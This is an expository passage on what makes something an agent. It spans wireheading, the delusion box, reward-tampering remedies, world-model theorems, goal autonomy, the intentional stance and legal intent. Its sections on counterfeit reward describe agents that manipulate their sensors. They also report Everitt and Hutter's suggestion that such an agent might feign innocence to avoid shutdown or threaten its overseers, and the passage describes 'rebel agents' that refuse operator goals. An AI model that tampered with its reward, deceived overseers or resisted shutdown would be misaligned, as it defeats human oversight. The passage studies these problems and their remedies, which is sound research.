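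A blanket ban on altering perceptions would go too far, because a designer would want an agent to correct inaccurate readings. Suppose the usage report wrongly counts files the user has deleted, so it reads 80 percent when the disk is 62 percent full. Correcting the report changes nothing on the disk, but without the correction the program will archive files needlessly.

A householder can trick a thermostat's sensor with a bag of ice, but the thermostat can't tamper with the sensor itself, because it can only switch the heating on or off. To tamper on purpose, an agent needs a wider range of actions and some ability to predict their results. More capable agents are therefore more susceptible to this problem.

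Franklin and Graesser's clause about later sensing does not help here. A program that only rewrote its own usage report every hour would satisfy the clause more directly than Sumpy does, because it next reads exactly what it wrote. Whether rewriting the report also serves the program's agenda depends, again, on whether that agenda concerns the report or the disk.

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau formalized the problem mathematically in their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They put a device called the delusion box between each agent, modelled on AIXI, and its environment. The environment sends an observation o, the box applies a function d, and the agent receives d(o). At first d leaves every observation unchanged, but the agent can reprogram it as part of any action. The box represents any shortcut a real agent might find to control its own inputs, such as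 reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let p be the probability it gives to the box existing, and r the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Using the box is worth at least p. Leaving it alone is worth at most pr + (1 − p), because no reward exceeds 1. The box is therefore the better choice once

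p > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If honest work yields 0.9, the agent has to be about 91 percent sure. A higher reward for honest work delays the switch, but the agent doesn't need to be certain as long as that reward is below the maximum. Ring and Orseau assumed that the agent had explored enough to reach the required confidence.

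They also considered an agent that earns utility only once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal. The utility halves with every step the agent takes. If reaching the goal takes ten steps and faking the observation takes one, the agent will use the box when it puts the probability that the box will work above 2⁻⁹, or about one in 500. Another agent, which earns utility by correctly predicting its next observation, sets the box to produce an easily predicted sequence, much as an agent whose only goal was to avoid surprise would sit in a dark room.

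The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, so it looks for observations it can't predict. It can learn little from the output of a box it programmed itself, and using the box constantly would stop the agent from learning about the environment behind it.

The three agents that use the box differ in how much accurate information about the world they give up. The reinforcement learner has to falsify only its reward, so it still receives accurate information about everything else. The other two have to replace their observations, so they no longer receive accurate information about the world.

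Ring and Orseau offered "arguments" for these results, not full proofs. For the knowledge seeker, they argued only about a version that already knows its environment, and expected the learning version to behave similarly. Their box also makes tampering unusually easy, since it works on every input and carries no penalty. If tampering carried a penalty of a tenth of the maximum reward, an agent that could get 95% of the maximum without tampering would have no reason to tamper.

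### Remedies for counterfeit reward

In their chapter in Abbass and colleagues' edited volume, Everitt and Hutter discussed the same problem, which they described as counterfeiting reward. Researchers also call it wireheading, after an experiment in which rats incessantly pressed a button that activated a wire in their brain's pleasure centre, and did not stop to eat. Everitt and Hutter regarded drugs and contraception as human examples, because people use them to obtain pleasure without the survival and reproduction that pleasure evolved to promote.

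A designer could make the reward channel hard to alter, for instance by removing the disk program's permission to edit its usage report. Everitt and Hutter thought that this would help but that the safety would be brittle, because it challenges the agent to use its intelligence against the designer's precautions. They added that an agent with a counterfeited reward might act innocently to avoid being shut down, or might threaten the people who could shut it down. An agent built to maximise reward has no reason of its own to leave the channel alone, since controlling its inputs may be the most effective way to maximise reward.

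The remaining remedies change what the agent pursues. Everitt and Hutter accepted that knowledge-seeking agents do not counterfeit reward, but such agents are hard to use for anything except scientific research. For example, a knowledge-seeking disk program might learn a lot about the disk without freeing any space.

A more practical idea is to have the agent maximise a utility function, a rule that scores each state of the world. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) develops this idea for agents that have to learn about their environment. The agent infers a model of the environment from its past actions and observations, then calculates utility from the states in that model. Hibbard gives the example of a dog owner whose dogs are out of sight. Hearing nothing, the owner concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and are reasonably happy. Because the owner cares about the dogs,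 the owner would want to avoid a delusion that hid their real condition.

In Hibbard's scheme, the utility of a history h of actions and observations is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) u(h, z),

where the sum runs over the possible histories z of the model's internal states. Suppose the disk program has rewritten its report to read 60 percent, remembers doing so, and now gives a 95 percent probability to the disk being 80 percent full and 5 percent to its being 60 percent full. Its expected gap after the first hour is 0.95 × 20 = 19, although the report matches the target exactly.

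*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of the point. It divides the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and the condition of the agent's sensors. If utility depends only on the inner state, an action's expected utility is the sum of each inner state's probability times its utility. The condition of the sensors does not enter this calculation, so the agent gains nothing by tampering with them. If utility depends only slightly on the sensors, the incentive to tamper is also small.

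Everitt and Hutter showed with a counterexample that the proof relies heavily on its assumption. They defined a utility function that scores a state by the reward the sensors report in that state. This is formally a function of the world's state, because sensors are part of the world, but an agent that maximises it will tamper. A disk program has the same flaw if its goal concerns the usage report, which is itself a file on the disk. The designer therefore has to specify which part of the world the agent's goal concerns.

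A goal about a disk is easy enough to specify formally, but Everitt and Hutter write in their chapter that a correct formal specification is next to impossible for a goal such as making people happy. An agent could instead learn the utility function from evidence, which is called value learning. But it may then tamper with the evidence so that it indicates a goal that is easier to satisfy.

In an example from the 2016 paper, a chess program assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and probability 1/3 to losing being worth 1. It can reach a neutral position, worth 0 either way, or it can lose on purpose and set its reward sensor to report 1. A genuine reward of 1 after a loss would prove that losing is worth 1. If the program treats the faked reward as genuine, it predicts that it will become certain that losing is worth 1, so it assigns this plan a value of 1 and ranks it above the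 neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter's remedy restricts the actions the program may take. For every state that an action might produce, the reward the program predicts must agree with its beliefs about the goal. If it loses and fixes the sensor, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but by its beliefs about the goal a loss should earn 1 with a probability of only 1/3. The mismatch rules the plan out. Losing with an honest sensor remains available and is worth

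2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3,

so the program chooses the neutral position.

The restriction is a precise version of the earlier test for beliefs that move in a foreseeable direction. Seeing milk in the fridge should change someone's expectation of finding it, but deciding to look should not by itself. The program can still learn what its goal is, but it can't choose an action based on what it foresees the evidence will show. The designer also doesn't have to list every possible form of tampering or find the part of the agent's model that represents its sensors.

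Everitt and Hutter tested the method in a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions. Each state combined one of five situations with one of four sensor conditions: accurate, reversed, stuck at the lowest reward or stuck at the highest. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the highest reward. The restricted agent took only permitted actions, which left the sensor accurate under most settings.

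The proof covers only one action followed by one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences as an open question. It assumes that the agent has at least one permitted action, that its sensors are accurate unless it tampers with them, and that when they are accurate, its predictions of reward agree with its beliefs about the goal. In the simulation, the researchers obtained this agreement by giving the agent two states in which they knew the sensor was accurate, so the method needs some readings known to be accurate to start from.

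The restriction also removes only the incentive to tamper with the sensor. If the chess program reaches the neutral position with its sensor stuck at 0, it hasn't violated the restriction, because 0 is the reward it would expect there anyway. The restriction doesn't stop somebody else from altering the sensor either.

### When the model is wrong

An agent that calculates utility from its model of the world depends on that model being right. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and picks it up to dry their hair. Such failures are much simpler than wireheading, and the remedies for wireheading don't prevent them.

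Suppose the disk program's intent concerns the disk, as it should, but its model is wrong about the archiving tool. The program predicts that the tool will move old files to a server, but the tool only copies them. The program compresses and archives, expecting a total gap of 5. The disk stays 65 percent full in the second hour, so the true total is 5 + 15 = 20.

An agent whose goal concerns the world needs accurate perception to find out when its model is wrong, so it has a reason to protect its sensors. An agent whose goal concerns the sensor readings themselves has a reason to corrupt those readings.

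A mistake about what the goal refers to is harder to correct. Hibbard's agent starts with a specification, such as a description or a set of images, and searches its learned model for something that matches. Hibbard acknowledged that the agent may find no match and either fail or keep searching. The specification could also match the wrong thing. A disk program that had learned only from usage reports might model each report as leading to the next, with no separate disk, since such a model could predict the reports well. The specification "how full the disk is" would then match the report, and the program would again have a reason to rewrite the report.

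Hibbard supported the approach with two examples instead of a general proof, and did not expect it to work in every environment. Hibbard argued that it should work for agents in the physical world because their designers know in advance what kinds of object the agents will find there. This argument is reasonable for objects such as people and buildings, but it is less reassuring when an agent's model consists of the internal states of a neural network, because designers may struggle to tell which states represent a building.

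An agent can also acquire false beliefs by treating its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes this fault in sequence models, which predict the next item in a series and include language models. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize, and a model learns from records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box. The expert's choice in these records is therefore conclusive evidence of where the prize is. When the model has to choose without being told where the prize is, it treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. It predicts with certainty that it will find the prize in whichever box it picks, although the chance is only one half if the prize is equally likely to be in either box.

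The same could happen to a disk program that learned from the logs of an administrator who ran the archiving tool only when the server was working. After starting the tool itself, the program would conclude that the server was working. To avoid this mistake, an agent has to distinguish what it did from what it observed, because it learns nothing new about where the prize is from its own choice to open a box.

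Instructions can also mislead an agent about its situation. If somebody tells the disk program that a real disk is simulated, the program may delete files it would otherwise have kept. A goal about the world does not prevent this kind of error, because the agent applies the goal to the world it thinks it is in.

### How much an agent has to know

A thermostat works with a single reading, and the one fact it relies on, that heating makes the room warmer, is built into its wiring. Control theorists have long asked whether more demanding goals require more awareness.

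Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that a regulator has to model what it regulates. Suppose the weather is cold, mild or warm, with fixed probabilities, and a regulator responds by setting the heating to high, low or off. The weather and the response together determine the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes,

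H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

which is zero if the temperature is always the same and rises as it becomes less predictable. The best regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible.

The proof supposes that a best regulator sometimes responds to cold weather in a way that leads to 18 degrees and sometimes in a way that leads to 20. A designer could then make one response more frequent so that the probabilities of the two temperatures become more unequal, which always lowers the entropy. For example, two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97 bits. This would mean the original regulator was not the best, which contradicts the assumption. In any given weather, all of a best regulator's responses must therefore lead to the same temperature, so the designer can keep one response and drop the others without changing the temperature. The result is a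 rule that assigns one response to each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby called this rule a model.

This is much less than the title suggests. The theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators, and Conant and Ashby conceded that others may do equally well without being models, although they called these unnecessarily complex. A regulator can also count as a model of the weather while following a rule that does not depend on the weather. For example, if a room is so well insulated that it stays at 20 degrees whatever happens outside, always leaving the heating off is as good as any other rule. Low entropy also does not mean a good outcome, since a broken heater in a cellar that is always at 5 degrees achieves an entropy of zero.

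Conant and Ashby also called regulation that responds to errors, as a thermostat does, "primitive and demonstrably inferior", because an error has to occur before the device can correct it. A cow has a centre in its brain that produces more heat when its blood cools. But when ice-cold air blows past the animal, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold air before the blood cools. Acting on causes requires some connection, learned or inherited, between cold air now and cold blood later. That connection is closer to what people usually mean by a model than a rule matching responses to weather is.

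In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) used a different notion of a model to prove a theorem that covers every good regulator. They represented the agent and its environment as deterministic machines that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a set of good states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting states, the combined system stays in the good set forever. They proved that an observer can always interpret a good regulator's internal states as beliefs about its environment, which the agent updates consistently as new input arrives.

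Those beliefs may be trivial, because the theorem sets no minimum on how much a regulator has to know. A heater with no sensor might run constantly and happen to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can credit it with the belief that the room is in that range, which never changes and is never false. The theorem can therefore cover simple robots that perform tasks with no apparent model, which had looked like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. Virgo and colleagues emphasised that these beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones.

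Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, did find a minimum, for agents that can pursue many different goals. By a world model they meant an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. Their agent accepts goals as instructions. A goal may be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but for every goal of this kind its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every P, with an error of at most

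√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof recovers these probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose the disk program's archive command works 70 percent of the time. Somebody asks the program to run it ten times and to choose one of two goals, either at most r successes or more than r. If r is 6, more than 6 is the better choice, with a 65 percent chance. If r is 7, at most 7 is better, with a 62 percent chance. An ideal program will therefore switch goals between r = 6 and r = 7, and the questioner can infer that the command works between about 65 and 74 percent of the time. More attempts would narrow the range. The program can't make these choices well without information about how often the command works, though it never has to state a probability.

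For an ideal agent and an event with a probability of one half, goals with 51 sub-goals limit the error to 0.1. An agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate needs goals with 101 sub-goals for the same limit. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue goals with enough sub-goals. For rare events, the limit is much larger relative to the event's probability. With 51 sub-goals and a probability of 1 percent, the error could be as large as 2 percentage points, so an agent could meet the standard without having learned whether the event ever happens.

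Agents with only immediate goals need no such model. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is ideal at goals it must achieve with its next action, its choices carry no information about the exact probabilities of outcomes. The agent only has to pick the action most likely to work. This fits the thermostat, which relies on heating to warm the room but needs no estimate of how much the temperature will rise.

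Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition. The researchers still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer sequences. The theorem's condition therefore seems stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

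The theorem also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that its probabilities don't change, and that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. A disk doesn't meet the last assumption if somebody deletes a photograph that has no backup, because the agent can't get it back. The theorem doesn't cover agents that nobody can give new goals, such as Sumpy. Richens and colleagues also claim only that the agent's choices contain the information in a world model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

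They described a variant in which an agent chooses well by its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The same questions then recover the agent's model instead of the true probabilities. An overseer could in principle use this to discover that a disk program expects its archiving tool to free space when the tool only makes copies.

But the theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of its environment, so it does not cover cases where a usage report disagrees with the disk. Richens and colleagues wrote that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it saw only part of its environment. The disk program sees only part of its environment, since what it reads depends both on the disk and on whoever last edited the report.

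## Whose goals the agent pursues

Franklin and Graesser require an agent to pursue "its own agenda", yet they accept "goals designed in by some other agent" as such an agenda. An agent therefore doesn't have to be the source of its goals, and they never explain what else makes the goals its own. Three authors at Apple, whose definition Franklin and Graesser collected, had already written that agents have "their own agendas", but they used the phrase for an agent's ideas about how to accomplish a task.

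### Three meanings of "own"

In the weakest sense, a goal is the agent's own if it is inside the agent. When a child steers a toy car round a chair by remote control, the goal of avoiding the chair is in the child, and the car will hit the chair if the child looks away. When a robot vacuum cleaner avoids the chair, it does so because of something inside the robot. This sense fits Franklin and Graesser's text best. They wrote that an agent needs no other entity to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. The agent's agenda, wherever it came from, therefore has to work without a person to complete it.

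A stricter sense requires the agent to control which goals it takes on. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) distinguished executive autonomy, over how to carry out a goal, from motivational autonomy, over the goals themselves. An employee who must go to Paris but may choose the train has only executive autonomy over the trip. In a conference talk, Castelfranchi (2011) called having one's own goals the complete or true form of autonomy.

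Castelfranchi treated autonomy as a relation. Sanchis describes a version that Castelfranchi developed with Rino Falcone, in which an agent X is autonomous from an agent Y about a goal B. For example, an employee may be autonomous from an employer about where to live but not about when to start work.

An autonomous agent in this sense can still work for others. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a blog post on a book by Conte and Castelfranchi, explains that an agent adopts another's goal if it wants the other to achieve that goal for as long as it believes the other still wants to. For example, someone fetching a book for a friend will stop on hearing that the friend no longer needs it. A thermostat doesn't adopt goals in this way, since it has no beliefs about what people want and will go on heating an empty house.

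Castelfranchi argued that, to keep control of its goals, an agent should adopt another's goal only out of self-interest, and others should be able to influence its goals only indirectly. It also needs control of its beliefs, since a false belief can lead it to adopt a goal it would otherwise reject. Promises and threats can't change a belief. An employer can pay somebody to say a bridge is safe, but not to believe it. Such an agent may still choose badly. *Bounded autonomy* points out that agents can be wrong about their own interests, and that others can get them to adopt goals that do them no good.

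The strictest of the three senses requires an agent to generate its own goals. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, defined three kinds of entity, each a special case of the one before:

- an object has a set of possible actions and a set of attributes, or perceivable features;
- an agent is an object with at least one goal;
- an autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

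Luck and d'Inverno count much simpler things as agents than Franklin and Graesser do, including objects that perceive nothing. A cup is an agent while it holds somebody's coffee, because it serves that person's goal, and is just an object again when nobody has a use for it. A rock is an agent while a camper is using it to hammer in tent pegs.

The cup's goal comes from the drinker. If every goal came from another agent, the chain would never end, so Luck and d'Inverno concluded that some agents must generate goals from motivations. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, and a motivation is a desire or preference that can produce goals. Greed, for example, doesn't specify a state of affairs, but it may produce the goal of robbing a bank. They imagined a factory robot with motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates the goal of fitting tyres to cars,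 but when its power is low it may generate the goal of recharging instead. In a companion paper, *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (1995), they added that agents need to understand how others come to adopt goals, because they have to use one another's help.

The distinction between motivations and goals is less clear than it seems. Luck and d'Inverno defined the robot's hunger in terms of maintaining its power level, which is a state of affairs, just as a goal is. They also left how motivations generate goals to later work. A thermostat that chose its own setting each evening by weighing comfort against the price of gas would arguably meet their condition for autonomy, with only a few more lines of code than a programmable one.

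Compare three cases: an ordinary thermostat, a software assistant that somebody has asked to book a trip, and a fox.

| Meaning of "own" | Thermostat | Travel assistant | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal is inside the agent | Yes, as the dial setting | Yes, once it has stored the request | Yes |
| The agent can adopt or refuse goals | No, it accepts any setting | Only if its other goals can count against a request | Yes, it can abandon a chase that becomes too dangerous |
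| The agent generates goals | No | Only steps towards the trip, unless it also has motivations | Yes, as when hunger makes it hunt |

The fox did not choose to be hungry, however. If an agent's own goals had to originate within it, the fox's agenda would not be its own, because it came from evolution, just as the robot's would not be, because it came from an engineer. Saying that an agent generates its goals from motivations leaves open where the motivations came from.

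Neither the origin of a goal nor its benefit to the agent is a satisfactory test of whether the goal is the agent's own. A test based on benefit could draw on *Autonomy and Adaptive Behaviour*, which defines autonomy in behaviour as keeping essential variables within the limits an organism needs to survive, through its interaction with the environment. The fox's hunger would pass this test because it helps keep the fox alive, while fitting tyres does nothing for the robot. But a bird that exhausts itself feeding its chicks is surely pursuing its own goal, even though this doesn't help keep it alive. It therefore seems best to read Franklin and Graesser's "own" in the weak sense and to treat controlling and generating goals as further abilities that only some agents have.

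### How an agent revises its goals

Engineers have built programs with some of these further abilities. In the volume that Abbass and colleagues edited, Benjamin Johnson and four co-authors describe a model of goal reasoning called goal-driven autonomy. A planner gives the agent a plan and also predicts what the agent should observe while carrying it out. The agent then repeats four steps:

1. It compares its observations with the predictions and notes any discrepancies.
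2. It generates one or more explanations of what caused them.
3. It nominates goals that would be appropriate if the explanations were right.
4. It manages its whole set of goals by adding, changing or dropping some, and passes a selection to the planner.

After finding the disk fuller than expected, the disk program could look for another program that was filling it, or run the compression again in case it had failed. In the last step, it decides whether to pursue either goal before freeing more space by other means.

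An agent can't explain a discrepancy if it receives no sign of it. In tests on an underwater vehicle, the low-level control software at one point could not determine how the vehicle was moving. The vehicle strayed far from its course, and the software did not report this to the goal-reasoning agent. Johnson and colleagues thought more robust goal selection might mitigate such failures, but it would help only if the agent received some other sign of trouble.

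An early agent of this kind, ARTUE, formed goals by rules that its designers had written for situations they anticipated. Its successor, M-ARTUE, has three general motivators instead. The social motivator favours goals from human operators or teammates, the opportunity motivator favours saving resources and keeping options open, and the exploration motivator favours visiting new states. For each possible goal, M-ARTUE makes a plan and computes the score

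F = Σₘ uₘ fₘ,

where uₘ is the present urgency of motivator m and fₘ measures how well the plan satisfies it.

Suppose a rover can either drive to a place its operator has named or recharge. If we ignore exploration, the drive might have a fitness of 1 for the social motivator and 0.1 for opportunity, while recharging has 0 and 0.9. With a full battery, the urgencies might be 0.5 for social and 0.2 for opportunity, so the drive scores 0.52 and recharging 0.18. Later, when the battery is low and the operator is still waiting, the urgencies might be 0.6 and 0.9. The drive then scores 0.69 and recharging 0.81, so the rover recharges first.

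Johnson and colleagues report that M-ARTUE performed about as well as ARTUE in a simulation where up to three Mars rovers had to cross hazardous ground, although nobody had written goal-selection rules for that environment. M-ARTUE treats the operator's wishes as one of several considerations and can postpone them without having been told when to do so.

### Refusing a goal

Some agents can reject a goal. In their introduction, Abbass and colleagues say that an important requirement for trust is that a machine refuse when it knows an action would violate a critical condition, such as legality. Johnson and colleagues call agents that can object to goals or plans "rebel agents" and give several reasons for building them. The agent may have information that its operator lacks, the order may conflict with a moral model its designers gave it, or the task may be a poor fit for its abilities. A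 team might also want a member who proposes different goals, and a character in a training simulation might refuse an order if obeying would make it less believable.

An agent's refusal can reduce its operator's trust, or increase it if the objection shows expertise. Johnson and colleagues had not yet tested agents that refuse when they wrote. They planned to start with cases in which the operator can't see everything the agent sees, and wanted the agent to explain its refusal and negotiate.

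A refusal does not by itself show that a machine has control over its goals in Castelfranchi's sense, which requires the agent to turn down a goal because adopting it would not serve goals it already has. An overloaded lift refuses to move, but it is only following a rule that fixes in advance when to refuse. The same chapter describes controllers for unmanned vehicles that software generates from a logical specification that they are guaranteed to satisfy. If a vehicle lacks the fuel to reach its destination, its controller may send it back to refuel, but this too follows a rule fixed in advance. M-ARTUE comes closer to meeting Castelfranchi's condition because it chooses by making a comparison, though its designers chose what it compares.

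### Intrinsic motivation

In another chapter, Ron Sun describes Clarion, a computer model of the human mind that includes motivation. It starts with 17 primary drives, from food and sleep to fairness and curiosity. The strength of a drive is

strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline,

where the stimulus measures how relevant the situation is to the drive, the deficit measures how far the drive is from being satisfied, and the gain is an adjustable multiplier. Each possible goal receives support from the drives relevant to it. Clarion then picks a goal at random, with stronger goals more likely.

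Suppose an agent has found food and can keep it all or share some. Hunger, which favours keeping it all, has a strength of 0.4. Honour, the drive to follow social norms and avoid blame, favours sharing and has a strength of 0.6. If the odds of sharing are e raised to the power (0.6 − 0.4)/0.2, where 0.2 controls how random the choice is, the probability that the agent shares is 73 percent. Halving the gain on honour reduces its strength to 0.3 and the probability of sharing to 38 percent.

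Sun's simulation of a food-sharing society involved this kind of choice. The world was a grid of 200 by 200 squares, normally restocked every 40 cycles to a total of 2,400 food items, each with 50 units of energy. A benign version had 3,600 items and a harsh one had 1,200. The population started at its maximum of 120 agents. Each agent began with 60 units of energy, used one per cycle and lived for at most 350 cycles. An agent with 120 units could reproduce, giving 60 to its child. The child inherited its parent's internal make-up, with a 10 percent chance of a small mutation.

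The agents could support a central store. An agent that picked up food was supposed to contribute 20 of the 50 units, and agents with 10 units or fewer might receive 5 from the store. Cheats were fully detected and punished in some runs and not detected at all in others. Every agent had drives for food, reproduction and honour, which competed to determine its current goal. Sun set the gain on each drive to 0.5 or 1, which gave eight combinations.

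Agents generally lived longer when the food drive had more weight relative to the others. In the benign environment, agents with less emphasis on honour survived better. In the harsh environment the settings made little difference, and Sun's explanation was that an agent there had to concentrate on food to survive at all. The simulation shows that drives can change how a population fares even when the agents have the same senses and actions, but it does not show that agents with drives do better than agents with assigned goals, because every agent had drives.

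Clarion's list of drives includes autonomy, the drive to resist control by others, and deference, the drive to willingly follow somebody of higher status. This also complicates the question of whose goals an agent pursues, because an agent that obeys out of deference is pursuing someone else's goal to satisfy its own drive.

Kathryn Merrick, Adam Klyne and Medria Hardhienata apply simpler motives to swarms, groups of simulated robots or characters that move by a few shared rules. In one of their algorithms the goals come from outside, and each agent's motive determines which goals attract it. An agent rates a goal with incentive I at

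M = Iₘₐₓ − |I − Ω|,

where Iₘₐₓ is the largest incentive available and Ω is the incentive the agent likes best. If the largest incentive is 10, a power-motivated agent with Ω = 9 rates a goal of incentive 8 at 9 and a goal of incentive 2 at 3. An affiliation-motivated agent with Ω = 2, which prefers to avoid conflict over what others want, rates them at 4 and 10.

Another of their algorithms needs no list of goals. It scores camera images of a floor for novelty and favours moderately novel places as ones to visit, ranking them lower as they become familiar. In a simulation, robots gathered at hazards on the floor although nobody had given the system a description of a hazard. Merrick and colleagues suggest that this swarm is arguably more autonomous because it can generate its own goals. But a single central program computes the novelty and sends the locations to the robots. In Luck and d'Inverno's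 terms, the system as a whole may be autonomous while each robot only adopts goals from the central program.

### Goals in the system or in the description

All these accounts assume that an agent really has goals. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) asked what it means to have goals and described three ways to predict a system's behaviour. The physical stance is to apply the laws of physics to the system's parts. The design stance is to assume that the system works as its designer intended, as when someone expects an alarm clock to ring at the set time. The intentional stance is to treat the system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly.

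Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and extensively. Saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is predicts nothing we didn't already know, but for people the stance is indispensable. Dennett imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern, because they wouldn't see that many different movements would have placed the same order. On this view, an observer can see goals only by taking the intentional stance, but whether the stance works is a fact about the system.

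A thermostat is a marginal case. Saying that it wants the room at 21 degrees predicts what it will do, but its instruction leaflet also provides that information. Dennett noted that the same control mechanism, connected to other devices, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so little in the mechanism ties its "belief" to temperature. Adding senses and ways of acting would rule out more of these other interpretations, but there would be no definite moment at which the device began to have real beliefs.

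Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation.

 They compared two kinds of description. A device description states directly what output follows each input, while an agent description states a goal and derives the behaviour from it. If w is the probability one gives to the system being an agent before seeing it act, Bayes' rule gives

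P(agent | behaviour) = wA / (wA + (1 − w)D),

where A and D are the probabilities that the agent descriptions and the device descriptions give to the observed behaviour. Simpler descriptions of either kind carry more weight.

They illustrated the method with an object moving on a grid. In a simplified version, an object on a grid of 100 squares keeps taking a shortest route to one particular square. A device description that treats each square separately gives each new move a probability of 1/4. An agent description has only a 1 in 100 chance of naming the right goal, but with the right goal it gives each move a probability of at least 1/2, because at most two directions lie on a shortest route. After ten moves, the agent description is ahead by a factor of at least 2¹⁰/100, or about 10. If the object had moved in a straight line, a simple rule would have predicted its path equally well,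 and the advantage would have disappeared.

For the thermostat, "turn the heating on below 21 degrees" is about as short as "keep the room at 21 degrees", and both predict the same behaviour in an ordinary house, so observing it there favours neither description. Observation would favour the first if somebody reconnected the thermostat to a machine that blew cold air. A system that wanted warmth and could learn would turn the machine off, but the thermostat would leave it on as the room got colder. To keep describing the thermostat as having a goal, an observer would have to add that it believes the machine gives heat and that no evidence could change this belief, which makes the description longer.

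In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), David Abel and co-authors argued that nobody can measure a system's agency without first choosing a frame of reference. They argued that four properties others consider essential to agency each depend on this choice. An observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, which variables count when asking whether the system is the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and what counts as adapting. The choice of goals matters because any behaviour serves some goal, even if it is only the goal of behaving that way.

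In their account, whether a thermostat is an agent depends on how an observer describes it. Observers may differ on whether the system includes the heater, and on whether the thermostat adapts when it switches on in the cold or just applies the same rule as before. Each description still has a right answer, just as a passenger's speed has a correct value whether it is measured relative to the train or the track. But physicists can convert one speed into the other, and there is no comparable rule for agency.

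Part of the choice might be avoidable. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) looked for agents in simple mathematical universes that have the same laws everywhere, and proposed that an entity is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. The system's own statistics would then determine its boundary. But a soap bubble also has this property. The thesis also defines action and perception, but not what it means to pursue a goal.

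### Intent in law

Courts can't wait for a theory of goals, because whether a killing is murder may depend on what the killer intended. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, used criminal law, mainly English, to write definitions that a court or a programmer could apply to software. An agent directly intends a result by taking an action if it meets four conditions:

- it could have chosen another action;
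- it can observe or infer the result;
- by its own estimate, the action can cause the result;
- it aims at the result, or by its own estimate some other available action was less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend a result that is unlikely. An assassin who fires from so far away that a hit is improbable still intends to kill. An agent also intends whatever it brings about as a necessary means. Ashton cites a man who bribed a mayor to expose corruption, and the court found that he still intended to corrupt an official. Suppose the travel assistant, told to get its user onto a full flight, cancels another passenger's booking. If it meets the conditions, it directly intends the cancellation, even though the user supplied the goal and never thought of achieving it that way.

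The last condition is too broad. Ashton included its second half because courts have to infer a person's aims from their choices. But a patient who has a tooth pulled expects pain and could have avoided it by staying home, so by this condition the patient directly intends the pain. Elsewhere Ashton treats the pain as only obliquely intended, the legal term for a foreseen side effect of what someone is trying to do.

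A thermostat's setting can count as its intent in the action trinity, but it has no intent in Ashton's sense because it does not predict what its actions will cause. Ashton expects intent to be easier to judge in software than in people because investigators can often inspect a program's predictions, though some learning programs choose actions without explicitly predicting the results.

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a court in Singapore had to decide whose state of mind counts when programs deal with each other. A fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades with B2C2's program at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because B2C2 had known of the mistake. The programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so the court considered what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, months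 before the trades. Quoine lost because it could not show that the programmer had believed anyone accepting such a price would be doing so by mistake. Ashton cites a commentator's view that this reasoning depends on the programs being deterministic, and that courts might instead adapt the rules for a person who acts on another's behalf when a program learns its behaviour.

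## How long an agent must last

An agent can pursue a goal only while it lasts, and both definitions include a condition about time. Franklin and Graesser require an agent to operate continuously over some period, while Abbass and colleagues require it to withstand the hardships of its environment. Both conditions are called persistence, but a system can meet one without the other. Both differ from Tugby's persistence, which means correcting for disturbances on the way to a goal.

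### Continuous operation and resilience

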